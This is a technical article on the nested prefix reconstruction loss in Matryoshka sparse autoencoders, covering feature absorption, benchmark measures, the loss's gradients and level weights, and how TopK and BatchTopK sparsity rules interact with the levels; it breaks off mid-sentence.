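# The nested prefix reconstruction loss in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

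## Sparse autoencoders and the problem with a single flat dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what those activations represent. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person could name, such as "punctuation mark" or "female name". A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting doll, is a variant whose dictionary has an order. Its loss requires the first part of the list to reconstruct the activation on its own, and requires the same of successively longer first parts, up to the full list. This loss is almost the only difference from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and it is meant to address problems that arise without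 it.

The method relies on the assumption that a model's activations are roughly linear combinations of many directions, only a few of which are present in any one input. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers worked on the same kind of decomposition decades ago, but their algorithms usually ran a new search for the best coefficients for every signal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such a search does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder instead uses an encoder to compute the coefficients in one pass.

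### Encoder, decoder and sparsity rule

Write $x$ for the activation vector and $m$ for the dictionary width, the total number of hidden units. The encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, the two $b$ terms are learned biases, and $\sigma$ is an activation function whose outputs are mostly zero and never negative. Each hidden unit is called a latent. Latent $i$ has an activation $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input and a decoder direction $d_i$ that is the same for every input. The latent is active on an input when $f_i(x) > 0$. The word "feature" is best reserved for a direction that the data contain. The experimenter knows the features in synthetic data but has to assume they exist in a language model.

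The usual training loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, which some designs omit, penalises activations that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The third, also optional, addresses dead latents (those that have stopped firing) by training them to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave. It has a small weight, typically 1/32.

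Researchers measure a sparse autoencoder's sparsity by L0, the average number of active latents per input, and its reconstruction quality by variance explained, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction preserves. Variance explained equals one minus the ratio of the summed squared error to the summed squared distance of the inputs from their mean. More active latents make reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison of two dictionaries holds L0 fixed. Researchers also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the language model and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become.

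Training has to keep L0 low, but gradient descent can't minimise L0 directly because it is a count, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The older solution is to use an L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i |f_i|$, together with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network can lower this penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to match, so trainers normally hold every $d_i$ at length one. Even then, L1 penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so activations are too small when a feature is clearly present.

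TopK removes the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input, setting the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed this per-input limit by keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs. L0 still averages $k$, but in one of their dictionaries some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. After training there is no batch to select from, so a single global threshold, estimated from training batches, determines which latents are active. JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start of training. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and activations below it become zero while those above it pass unchanged. Training penalises L0 through an approximate gradient.

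### Why the latents have no order

None of these rules gives a latent's position any meaning. The reconstruction is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't matter. Swapping latent 7 with latent 4,000, along with their encoder rows, biases, decoder directions and any thresholds, leaves $\hat{x}$ the same for every input. The sparsity rules are also unaffected, because L1 is another sum, TopK and BatchTopK select latents by size, and JumpReLU's thresholds move with their latents. Every trained dictionary therefore has $m!$ equivalent orderings, including its own, with the same loss. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) made this point about autoencoders and sparse coding in general in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, and complained that this symmetry makes separate training runs hard to compare.

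The latents in an ordinary dictionary are in no particular order, so the first 2,048 of 65,536 are an arbitrary sample, and there is no reason to expect them to reconstruct anything well on their own. The dictionary is flat in the sense that it may contain both "punctuation mark" and "question mark" without indicating which is more general.

### The latent that stopped firing on "Lily"

The width of a dictionary changes what its latents mean, so sorting the latents after training does not solve the problem of flatness. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) show this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders of six widths, from 30 to 10,000 latents, on a four-layer language model that had learned from simple children's stories.

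In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words in general: "she", "her", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The dictionary with 1,000 latents has a close counterpart, but it doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because a new latent specific to each name fires instead. Someone who read only the activations would conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name. That information is now in the decoder direction of the "Lily" latent, which combines "female" and "Lily".

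In absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Splitting goes further and breaks the general latent into specialised ones. In the bad case no general latent is left, so a dictionary has latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation. Splitting can also be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which coined the term absorption, found a "starts with L" latent split into one for capital L and one for lowercase, both easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to detect because the damaged latent still looks like a latent for the general concept on most inputs.

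A sparsity rule favors absorption. Let $p$ be the direction for "female" and $c$ the direction for "Lily", at right angles and each of length one. An ordinary female word produces the activation $p$, and the token "Lily" produces $p + c$. A faithful dictionary has latents with directions $p$ and $c$, and on "Lily" both fire with strength 1. An absorbing dictionary has latents with directions $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and on "Lily" only the second fires, with strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but on "Lily" the absorbing dictionary uses one active latent instead of two, and the L1 norm of its latent activations is about 1.41 instead of 2. Even a tiny $\lambda$ therefore gives the absorbing dictionary a lower loss. TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty, but they also favor absorption because it frees an active latent that the dictionary can use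 for some other part of the input.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a controlled setting. They built data from four known features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Then they let the second feature (present in 5% of inputs) occur only alongside the first (present in 25%). The latent for the first feature no longer fired when the second was present, and the latent for the second had a decoder direction that combined both. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features cleanly. It learned the absorbing dictionary even though, at those rates, that dictionary averages only slightly fewer active latents for the pair than the faithful one (0.25 against 0.30).

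Using a narrower or less sparse dictionary reduces absorption somewhat. In several hundred published dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at greater widths and at lower L0, but no setting eliminated it. A narrow dictionary also lacks the specific latents that wide dictionaries are trained to provide, and it is prone to hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* (2025) is the main account of this problem. The standard advice had been to train dictionaries of several widths and evaluate each, but this takes a lot of compute and doesn't show how the latents in one dictionary relate to those in another.

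### How researchers measure the damage

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the usual measure of absorption relies on a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues train a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the model's activations. They find the latent or latents that best track the letter, and look for tokens where the probe is right but those latents do not fire. In one dictionary, the main "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the probe direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter, and that effect vanished once the researchers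 had removed the probe direction from it. This is good evidence that absorption is not just an artifact of how one interprets the activations.

Their absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if a single absorbing latent has a clearly dominant causal effect and the main latents do not activate at all, so the rate probably understates how often absorption occurs.

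*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark suite used in most later comparisons, changed the definition of the absorption score. Its score is the fraction of the dictionary's output along the probe direction that comes from absorbing latents instead of the main ones, averaged over tokens. It counts partial absorption, where the main latent still fires but weakly, and it can attribute absorption to several latents at once. Lower is better on both measures, though SAEBench's charts plot one minus the score. Absorption figures from the two definitions are not on the same scale.

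Three other SAEBench measures recur in work on Matryoshka dictionaries, and on all three higher is better:

- Sparse probing picks the one latent (or the few) that best separates examples of a concept from non-examples, and reports how accurately a classifier built on it alone performs. The original version covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, among them professions, languages and sentiment.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has learned an accidental link, such as one between profession and gender. It zeroes a small set of latents tied to the unwanted concept and measures how far accuracy on the intended one recovers.
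- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents most relevant to one class and compares the harm to that class's probe with the harm to the probes for other classes.

These measures are not equally reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, re-ran them on one unchanged dictionary with different random seeds. Two single-run scores for one-latent sparse probing had to differ by about 0.035 for the gap to be meaningful. SCR and TPP were less reliable. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as training went on, so less-trained dictionaries scored higher. On synthetic data, SCR fell as true quality rose when many latents were zeroed. Chanin advises against using either to evaluate sparse autoencoders. In another test of close variants of one design, with three training runs each, only seven of 34 measures could confidently distinguish the variants, and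 four of those seven were plain reconstruction measures. The audit did not cover absorption, which Chanin treats as a diagnosis of one specific fault rather than a measure of general quality. An advantage in SCR or TPP alone is therefore weak evidence for any choice in the loss, especially when the dictionaries being compared are nearly alike.

### Where the ordered dictionary came from

The idea of training the first part of a code to work alone is much older than its use against absorption. In nested dropout, Rippel and colleagues drew a random cut-off at each training step, dropped every hidden unit after it and trained the rest to reconstruct the input. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random cut-off with a short list of fixed lengths, typically doubling from 8 to 2,048, and summed the losses at all of them.

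Two independent applications to sparse autoencoders followed in December 2024, about a week apart and under the same name. Noa Nabeshima drew most of the prefix lengths at random for each batch, while Bart Bussmann and colleagues fixed them before training. The two groups then collaborated on the 2025 paper that contains the "Lily" example, where they tried both methods.

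## The loss and how it is computed

The nested loss begins with a choice of $n$ prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$, the last of which is the whole dictionary. Each prefix defines a level, and level $\ell$ reconstructs the input from the first $m_\ell$ latents and the decoder bias:

$$\hat{x}^{(\ell)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m_\ell} f_j(x)\, d_j .$$

The nested loss is the weighted sum of the squared errors of all levels. With the optional terms included, the training loss is

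$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \beta_\ell \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(\ell)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S_\ell(f(x)) \right) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Here $\beta_\ell \geq 0$ is the level weight, $S_\ell$ is the sparsity penalty on only the first $m_\ell$ latents, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ mean what they do in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. *Feature Hedging* introduces the form above, in which $\beta_\ell$ scales both the error and the sparsity penalty at each level. Bussmann and colleagues give every level a weight of one in their standard version, so their formula has no $\beta$, though they also tested unequal weights. If every weight except the last is zero, the loss is that of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

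The main dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues have 65,536 latents and five levels, with prefix lengths 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Some trainers instead specify the share of the dictionary in each block (the latents that one level adds to the level before it) and calculate the prefix lengths from those shares. *VFUSE* (Yu and Olson, 2026) uses this method to apply the loss to a protein-design model, with 12,288 latents in five blocks that grow from 6.25% to 37.5% of the total.

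Zaigrajew (2025) uses the name "Matryoshka sparse autoencoder" for a different design, which sums losses over several values of $k$ in TopK instead of several prefix lengths. TopK selects latents by the size of their activations, so this loss doesn't put the latents in any order.

### The sparsity and auxiliary terms

With TopK or BatchTopK there is no sparsity penalty, so $S_\ell = 0$. With an L1 penalty, the loss counts a latent's activation once for every level that contains the latent, so it penalizes early latents more than late ones. Bussmann and colleagues used the L1 penalty in their synthetic-data experiment.

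The sparsity penalty is larger for early latents, even though they should fire most often. Their reconstruction errors also count more, by the same factor, so the trade-off between error and sparsity is the same at every level. A uniform penalty can upset this balance. In nested dropout, the reconstruction gradient shrinks toward the end of the code, and Rippel and colleagues found that a uniform penalty on the weights would overwhelm it there. They had to set a separate penalty strength for each unit.

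The auxiliary term has a similar problem. Bussmann and colleagues kept the standard version, whose target is the error of the full dictionary, but a dead latent in the first block belongs to a level with a much larger error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, therefore uses a separate auxiliary loss for each level. The dead latents in a block learn to reconstruct the error of the level that ends with that block, and the term shrinks when the block has few dead latents. The paper reports that this worked better than the standard version, especially at low L0.

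### One training step

The example code that Bussmann and colleagues published for BatchTopK does the following with each batch:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from the inputs, multiply by the encoder matrix and apply a ReLU. This gives the activations of all $m$ latents.
2. Apply BatchTopK once, to the whole dictionary. The levels do not make selections of their own, so training settles how many active latents fall in each block.
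3. Set the running reconstruction equal to the decoder bias.
4. Take the blocks in order. For each one, multiply its activations by its decoder directions, add the result to the running reconstruction, and record the squared error.
5. Sum the recorded errors and compute the gradient.

The code averages squared errors over the coordinates of $x$ instead of summing them, which scales all levels alike.

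Encoding each input once saves computation and also matters for absorption, because a latent has a single activation per input and every level that contains the latent uses that activation. The "female" latent therefore cannot be active on "Lily" in the short prefix but inactive in the full dictionary, where a "Lily" latent could represent "female" in its place.

The matrix arithmetic is the same as for one ordinary autoencoder of the full width. The encoder computes each latent once, and the decoder uses it once, however many levels there are. Each extra level adds only one more error vector to compute. Training a separate autoencoder at each of the five widths would require 118,784 latents instead of 65,536, or 81% more, and every input would have to be encoded five times.

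Bussmann and colleagues report that training with the nested loss at five levels took about 50% longer than training a standard sparse autoencoder. The extra time presumably comes from splitting one large matrix product into five smaller ones and storing the intermediate results. At these widths, nested training therefore saves less time over separate training than the operation count suggests. When each width is about double the last, training all the narrower autoencoders takes roughly as much compute in total as training the widest one. The saving is much larger when there are many levels or when their widths are close together.

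At the extreme, every prefix length from 1 to $m$ is a level. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that for a linear autoencoder this takes little more computation than ordinary training, because all the errors can be computed from a few shared matrices. Those matrices have a row and a column for every latent, so the saving depends on having far fewer latents than input dimensions. Sparse autoencoders have far more latents than input dimensions, and with 65,536 latents each matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries. In the nonlinear classifier that Talukder and colleagues also trained, every prefix needed its own pass through the output layer, so the computation per step grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

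In principle, sparsity could also reduce the number of errors to compute when the loss covers every prefix. The reconstruction changes only when the next latent added is active, so an input with 40 active latents has at most 41 different errors across all 65,536 prefixes.

### Which levels train which latents

Write $r^{(\ell)} = x - \hat{x}^{(\ell)}$ for the residual of level $\ell$, the part of the input that its reconstruction misses. The decoder direction $d_j$ enters $\hat{x}^{(\ell)}$ only if $j \leq m_\ell$, and it enters multiplied by $f_j(x)$. The gradient of the nested loss with respect to $d_j$ is therefore

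$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = -2\, f_j(x) \sum_{\ell\,:\,m_\ell \geq j} \beta_\ell\, r^{(\ell)} .$$

Gradient descent moves $d_j$ against this gradient, toward a weighted sum of the residuals (input minus reconstruction) at the levels that contain latent $j$. If the latent is inactive on an input, its decoder direction gets no gradient from that input. The same sum also trains the encoder. The derivative of the loss with respect to the activation $f_j(x)$ is minus twice the dot product of $d_j$ with this sum, plus the derivative of any penalty. Latents in the first block are trained on the reconstruction error at every level, while those in the last block are trained only on the full dictionary's error.

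The total weight behind latent $j$ is its cumulative weight,

$$w_j = \sum_{\ell\,:\,m_\ell \geq j} \beta_\ell .$$

Talukder and colleagues define this quantity for the case where every prefix length is a level, but it applies to any set of prefixes. The values for the five-level dictionary with equal weights are as follows.

| Block | Latents | Cumulative weight | Share from the full dictionary |
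|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2,048 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 2,049 to 6,144 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 6,145 to 14,336 | 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 14,337 to 30,720 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 30,721 to 65,536 | 1 | 100% |

Multiplying out the squares shows where these weights act. With $\tilde{x} = x - b_{\text{dec}}$, the nested loss equals

$$w_1 \lVert \tilde{x} \rVert^2 \;-\; 2 \sum_j w_j\, f_j\, (\tilde{x} \cdot d_j) \;+\; \sum_{i,j} w_{\max(i,j)}\, f_i f_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j) .$$

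The middle term lowers the loss when a latent points toward the input, in proportion to that latent's cumulative weight. The last term includes a penalty for each pair of active latents whose directions overlap, weighted by the cumulative weight of the later latent. Talukder and colleagues write this out for three latents, with every prefix length used as a level and all level weights equal to one. In the middle term, latents 1, 2 and 3 then have weights 3, 2 and 1. The penalty for overlap between latents 1 and 2 has weight 2, because two prefixes contain both, and the penalty for overlap of either with latent 3 has weight 1. In an ordinary autoencoder, all of these weights are equal.

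Bussmann and colleagues train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This cancels any constant factor, so a cumulative weight of 5 does not mean learning five times as fast. It does not cancel the mixture of residuals, which the last column of the table describes. In the first block, only a fifth of the weight comes from the full dictionary's error, and the rest comes from levels that lack some or all of the later latents.

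### A worked example: "female" and "Lily"

The "female" and "Lily" example shows how the mixture affects absorption. The parent "female" and the child "Lily" again have perpendicular unit directions $p$ and $c$, and the input is $p + c$. The dictionary has two latents and no bias. The short prefix contains only latent 1 and has level weight $\beta$, while the full dictionary contains both latents and has weight 1.

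In the unabsorbed dictionary, $d_1 = p$ and $d_2 = c$, and both latents fire with strength 1. The short prefix reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, so its squared error is 1. In the absorbed dictionary, latent 1 does not fire and latent 2 has the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. The short prefix reconstructs nothing, so its squared error is $\lVert p + c \rVert^2 = 2$.

| Dictionary | Error, short prefix | Error, full | Active latents, short prefix | Active latents, full |
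|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$ at each level that contains it, and $\beta$ multiplies the short prefix's cost as well as its error. The totals are

$$\text{unabsorbed: } \beta(1 + \lambda) + 2\lambda, \qquad \text{absorbed: } 2\beta + \lambda .$$

The unabsorbed dictionary has the lower loss when $\beta\lambda + \lambda < \beta$, that is, when

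$$\lambda < \frac{\beta}{1 + \beta} .$$

With $\beta = 0$, the ordinary sparse autoencoder, no positive $\lambda$ satisfies this condition, which is the earlier result that even a tiny penalty favors absorption. With equal weights, the threshold is 1/2. Raising $\beta$ further moves the threshold closer to 1 but never past it, because a larger $\beta$ also increases the penalty for firing latent 1 in the short prefix. If the loss penalized active latents only once, at the full level, the condition would be $\lambda < \beta$. The frequency of "Lily" does not affect the condition, since the two dictionaries have the same loss on inputs without the child.

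TopK has no $\lambda$, but a similar calculation applies because absorption frees a slot for another latent to be active. If that latent lies outside the short prefix and lowers the full dictionary's error by $v$, absorption lowers the total loss only when $v > \beta$. If it lies inside the short prefix and lowers both errors by $v$, the threshold is again $\beta/(1+\beta)$.

The nested loss can protect a parent from absorption by a child only if some prefix contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If both latents were in the short prefix, both dictionaries would have zero error at both levels, and the absorbed one would have the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$, as in an ordinary autoencoder. If the input is $ap + c$, silencing latent 1 adds $a^2$ to the short prefix's error instead of 1, and the threshold becomes $a^2\beta/(1+\beta)$, so a weakly present parent is easier to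 absorb.

*HiPACE* (2026) derives a related condition for whether the child's latent should fire at all. Once latent 1 represents the parent, the child's latent should fire when $\lambda$ is below the square of the child's strength, which is 1 in this example. Since $\beta/(1+\beta)$ is always less than 1, absorption starts to reduce the loss at a lower $\lambda$ than the one at which the child's latent should stop firing. The derivation assumes that the first latent points along the parent, and the paper acknowledges that the loss of the shortest prefix does not guarantee this by itself.

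Even in this case, a slightly tilted dictionary may have a lower loss than either of the two clean dictionaries compared. At the unabsorbed solution, the short prefix has residual $c$ and the full dictionary has none, so the gradient for $d_1$ is $-2\beta c$. Gradient descent therefore tilts $d_1$, the "female" direction, toward "Lily", which is the only way the short prefix can recover some of what it misses. This is hedging, and it comes from the same loss term that penalizes absorption.

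### Random prefixes as level weights

In the simplest version of random prefixes, the trainer draws one length $b$ from a distribution $q$ at each step and computes only the squared error $E_b$ of the first $b$ latents. Averaged over the draws, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{b \sim q}\left[ E_b \right] = \sum_{b=1}^{m} q(b)\, E_b .$$

The nested dropout objective of Rippel and colleagues is the nested loss with every prefix length $b$ as a level, weighted by the probability $q(b)$ of drawing that length. The gradient of the loss on one randomly drawn prefix is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the whole weighted sum. The cumulative weight of latent $j$ is the probability that the drawn prefix includes it ($b \geq j$).

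When a step uses several random lengths, the weight of length $b$ is the average number of times $b$ appears among them. In their synthetic-data experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used ten random prefixes per batch, with lengths drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution that favors short ones. They always included the full dictionary, which guarantees that every latent has a cumulative weight of at least one.

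Without that guarantee, late latents can go almost untrained. Rippel and colleagues trained one nested dropout autoencoder with 100 units, in which the chance of drawing a length above 50 was about 0.5% and the chance of reaching the last unit was about 0.003%. They worked around this by freezing each unit once it had converged and moving on to the next. The problem would be worse in a Matryoshka dictionary, because most of its latents are usually in the later blocks.

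Choosing prefix lengths and choosing level weights both set how much weight each prefix length gets in the loss. Halving the weight of the 2,048-latent prefix has the same effect, on average, as randomly leaving that prefix out of half the training steps. A fixed list of lengths gives zero weight to every length not on it. These choices can be described by cumulative weights $w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots \geq w_m$, where $w_i$ is the total weight on prefixes that include latent $i$. The cumulative weights determine the loss, because the weight on length $b$ is $w_b - w_{b+1}$ (taking $w_{m+1} = 0$). With fixed prefixes, the cumulative weight is constant within each block and drops at the block's end, while with random prefixes it can drop at every latent. Swapping neighboring latents that have the same cumulative weight doesn't change the loss.

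The equivalence holds for the average gradient, but training runs that share this average can still end differently. Drawing prefixes at random adds noise to the gradient, and Adam's rescaling depends on that noise as well as on the average. Switching from fixed to random prefixes usually changes the cumulative weights too, so a comparison isolates the effect of sampling only when both runs use the same cumulative weights.

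## How the sparsity rule divides active latents between levels

The number of active latents at each level depends on the sparsity rule as well as on the cumulative weights, which determine how much each latent's errors count in the nested loss. Under some rules a latent's activity depends only on the input, while under others it also depends on how strongly the other latents respond. This difference affects training and determines whether a prefix works on its own after training.

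### ReLU with an L1 penalty

With an L1 penalty at every level, an early latent's penalty and its reconstruction errors are multiplied alike, so its activation shrinks no more than a late latent's. To calculate the shrinkage, let latent $j$ have a decoder direction of length one, and let $p_\ell$ be the dot product of that direction with whatever level $\ell$ would miss if latent $j$ were silent. With the other latents held fixed, the activation that minimizes the loss is

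$$f_j = \frac{1}{w_j} \sum_{\ell\,:\,m_\ell \geq j} \beta_\ell\, p_\ell \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

or zero if this is negative. The first term is a weighted average of the $p_\ell$, and the second is the shrinkage, which is the same in every block.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of the sets of latents that fire together, gives each level its own penalty strength in the loss, so a trainer can penalize short prefixes more or less than long ones. A latent's shrinkage is then half the weighted average of the strengths at the levels that contain it.

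In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) averaged the squared errors of ten prefixes and added a single L1 penalty for the whole dictionary, outside the nested sum. The shrinkage is then $\lambda/(2w_j)$, where $w_j$ is the cumulative weight. This weight falls from 1 in the first block to 1/10 in the last, so the shrinkage rises from $\lambda/2$ to $5\lambda$. A latent in the last block therefore needs a component ten times as large to fire as a latent in the first block does.

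Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on an image model, using the same nested reconstruction loss with three sparsity rules. The error in the table is the share of variance that the reconstruction misses.

| Rule | L0 | Error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 6.75 | 0.60 | 6,331 |
| ReLU, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 150.69 | 0.22 | 2,773 |
| TopK, $k = 16$ | 16.00 | 0.32 | 529 |
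| TopK, $k = 32$ | 32.00 | 0.26 | 472 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 16$ | 16.04 | 0.32 | 230 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 32$ | 32.12 | 0.26 | 191 |

With the weaker penalty, 17% of the ReLU latents are dead even though about 151 fire on an average input. The heavy shrinkage in the late blocks may contribute to this, but the ReLU runs also lacked the auxiliary loss that the TopK and BatchTopK runs used to revive dead latents. TopK and BatchTopK can be compared more directly because both used this loss. They have the same error at each $k$, and BatchTopK leaves fewer than half as many dead latents.

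A penalty also doesn't fix L0 in advance. In their synthetic-data experiment, Bussmann and colleagues adjusted the penalty strength during training until L0 matched the true average of 1.2338 active features. With a language model the true average isn't known, so the trainer has to pick a target.

### One selection for all levels

TopK and BatchTopK select active latents once for the whole dictionary, so they don't reserve a fixed number for any level. Under TopK with $k = 32$, the shortest prefix could contain all 32 active latents on one input and none on the next.

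Bussmann and colleagues measured the resulting split in a dictionary of 36,864 latents for Gemma-2-2B, trained with BatchTopK and an average of 32 active latents.

| Prefix length | Share of dictionary | Active latents in prefix | Active latents the block adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 1/16 | 22 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 1/8 | 25 | 3 |
| 9,216 | 1/4 | 27 | 2 |
| 18,432 | 1/2 | 29 | 2 |
| 36,864 | 1 | 32 | 3 |

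The first sixteenth of the latents accounts for about two thirds of the 32 active latents. In an unordered dictionary, a sixteenth would account for about two.

The first block of latents is probably more active than the second mainly because it has to reconstruct the input alone, while the second only has to reduce the error the first leaves. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the high activity of early latents to the number of reconstruction objectives they take part in, but that can't be the whole explanation. The two blocks have 2,304 latents each and cumulative weights of 5 and 4, yet 22 latents are active in the first and 3 in the second.

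The split should therefore depend on the length of the first prefix. The dictionaries released in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* use BatchTopK with levels at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The first two levels have far fewer latents than the activation vectors have dimensions, to make it easier to study which features the dictionary learns first. A prefix of 128 latents can span at most 128 dimensions, so it leaves much of the input for later blocks to reconstruct, even if all of its latents fire.

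### How a late latent displaces an early one

BatchTopK selects activations from the whole dictionary by size alone, so a late latent can displace an early one that activates less strongly. This can happen even though silencing an early latent increases the nested loss more than silencing a late one.

Suppose the decoder directions are perpendicular and each activation equals the input's component along its direction. Silencing latent $j$ then adds $f_j^2$ to the error at every level that contains it, or $w_j f_j^2$ in total. Silencing an early latent with weight 5 and activation 0.5 adds 1.25 to the nested loss, while silencing a late latent with weight 1 and activation 1 adds 1. If only one of them can stay active, BatchTopK keeps the late latent because its activation is larger. To minimize the nested loss, it would have to rank latents by $\sqrt{w_j}\, f_j$ instead of $f_j$.

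Gradient descent can't correct such a choice directly, because a latent outside the selection gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss on that input. It can only adjust the encoder using inputs where the latent fires, and those changes may not carry over.

A related problem is that the short prefix's reconstruction depends on latents outside the prefix. If the late latents activate strongly on a batch, the cutoff rises and sets some weakly active early latents to zero, even though their own responses to the input haven't changed.

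### Using a prefix on its own

After training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, so each latent's activation no longer depends on the others. The first 2,304 latents have the same activations with or without the other 34,560, so a user who needs only the short prefix can run one sixteenth of the encoder.

TopK lacks this property. Applying it with $k = 32$ to the first 2,304 latents alone would activate 32 of them, whereas applying it to the full dictionary might activate only 22 of them. The extra latents were inactive on such inputs during training, so the prefix was not trained to reconstruct well with them active. To get the activations used in training, the user would have to run the full encoder, apply TopK to all the latents, and then discard those after the first 2,304.

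The fixed threshold only approximates the training rule, but probably closely. The main dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues have 65,536 latents and were trained on batches of 2,048 tokens. With $k = 40$, the rule keeps the largest 81,920 of about 134 million values in each batch, and a cutoff based on that many values should not move much between batches. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for a large release of dictionaries by Google DeepMind, describes a finer conversion that gives each latent its own threshold, chosen to match how often the latent was active under BatchTopK.

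A prefix can work alone, but it reconstructs less well than a dictionary trained for that size. Bussmann and colleagues trained five ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries, each matched to one prefix in both width and L0. The smallest had 2,304 latents and an L0 of 22, because a baseline with 32 active latents would have had an unfair advantage. The ordinary dictionaries explained more variance than the prefixes. The difference in next-token loss shrank as the prefix grew.

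### Separate selections and quotas

An alternative is to run TopK separately within each prefix, which would give every level a known number of active latents. But a latent could then have different activations at different levels, which would weaken the protection against absorption.

Suppose that, in the absorbing dictionary from the "female" and "Lily" example, the "female" latent still responds to "Lily" with strength 1 and each level allows one active latent. The short prefix selects "female" and has an error of 1, as in the unabsorbed dictionary. The full dictionary selects "Lily", which responds with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and has no error. Absorption saves the full dictionary one active latent without raising the short prefix's error. If all levels shared a single selection, silencing "female" would have raised that error.

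A trainer could instead set a quota of active latents for each block, for example 22, 3, 2, 2 and 3. Each latent would keep one activation for all levels, and late latents could no longer displace early ones. But the trainer would have to know a good split in advance, and places reserved for the first block could not go to later latents when an input has many specific features. Quotas also wouldn't remove the incentive for absorption, because turning off the "female" latent would still free a place for another latent in the first block.

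Quotas can also arise by accident when a dictionary is too large for one processor. For their multi-layer dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues divided the latents into shards on separate processors and had each shard select an equal share of the batch's active latents. They considered this a weak constraint, which it probably is when the latents are in no particular order, but it could be severe for a nested dictionary. If 16 shards divided the 36,864 latents by index, the first shard would get 2 of the 32 active latents instead of 22. Spreading each block across all the shards would avoid this, as would selecting globally before decoding, which McDougall and colleagues mention as a slower option.

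### Nesting over the number of active latents

The loss could instead form levels from only the latents that are active on a given input. If latents 2, 17 and 103 are active, it would score the reconstruction from latent 2, then from 2 and 17, then from all three. This would reward absorption. On "Lily", the unabsorbed dictionary has an error of 1 with "female" alone and 0 with both latents, for a total of 1. The absorbing dictionary has only one active latent, which reconstructs the input perfectly, so its total error is 0. The index-based loss discourages absorption because it scores the short prefix even when none of its latents are active.

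Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, also build levels from active latents, but they rank them by strength. They apply TopK to the whole dictionary several times, with $k$ doubling up to the dictionary width, and sum the weighted reconstruction errors:

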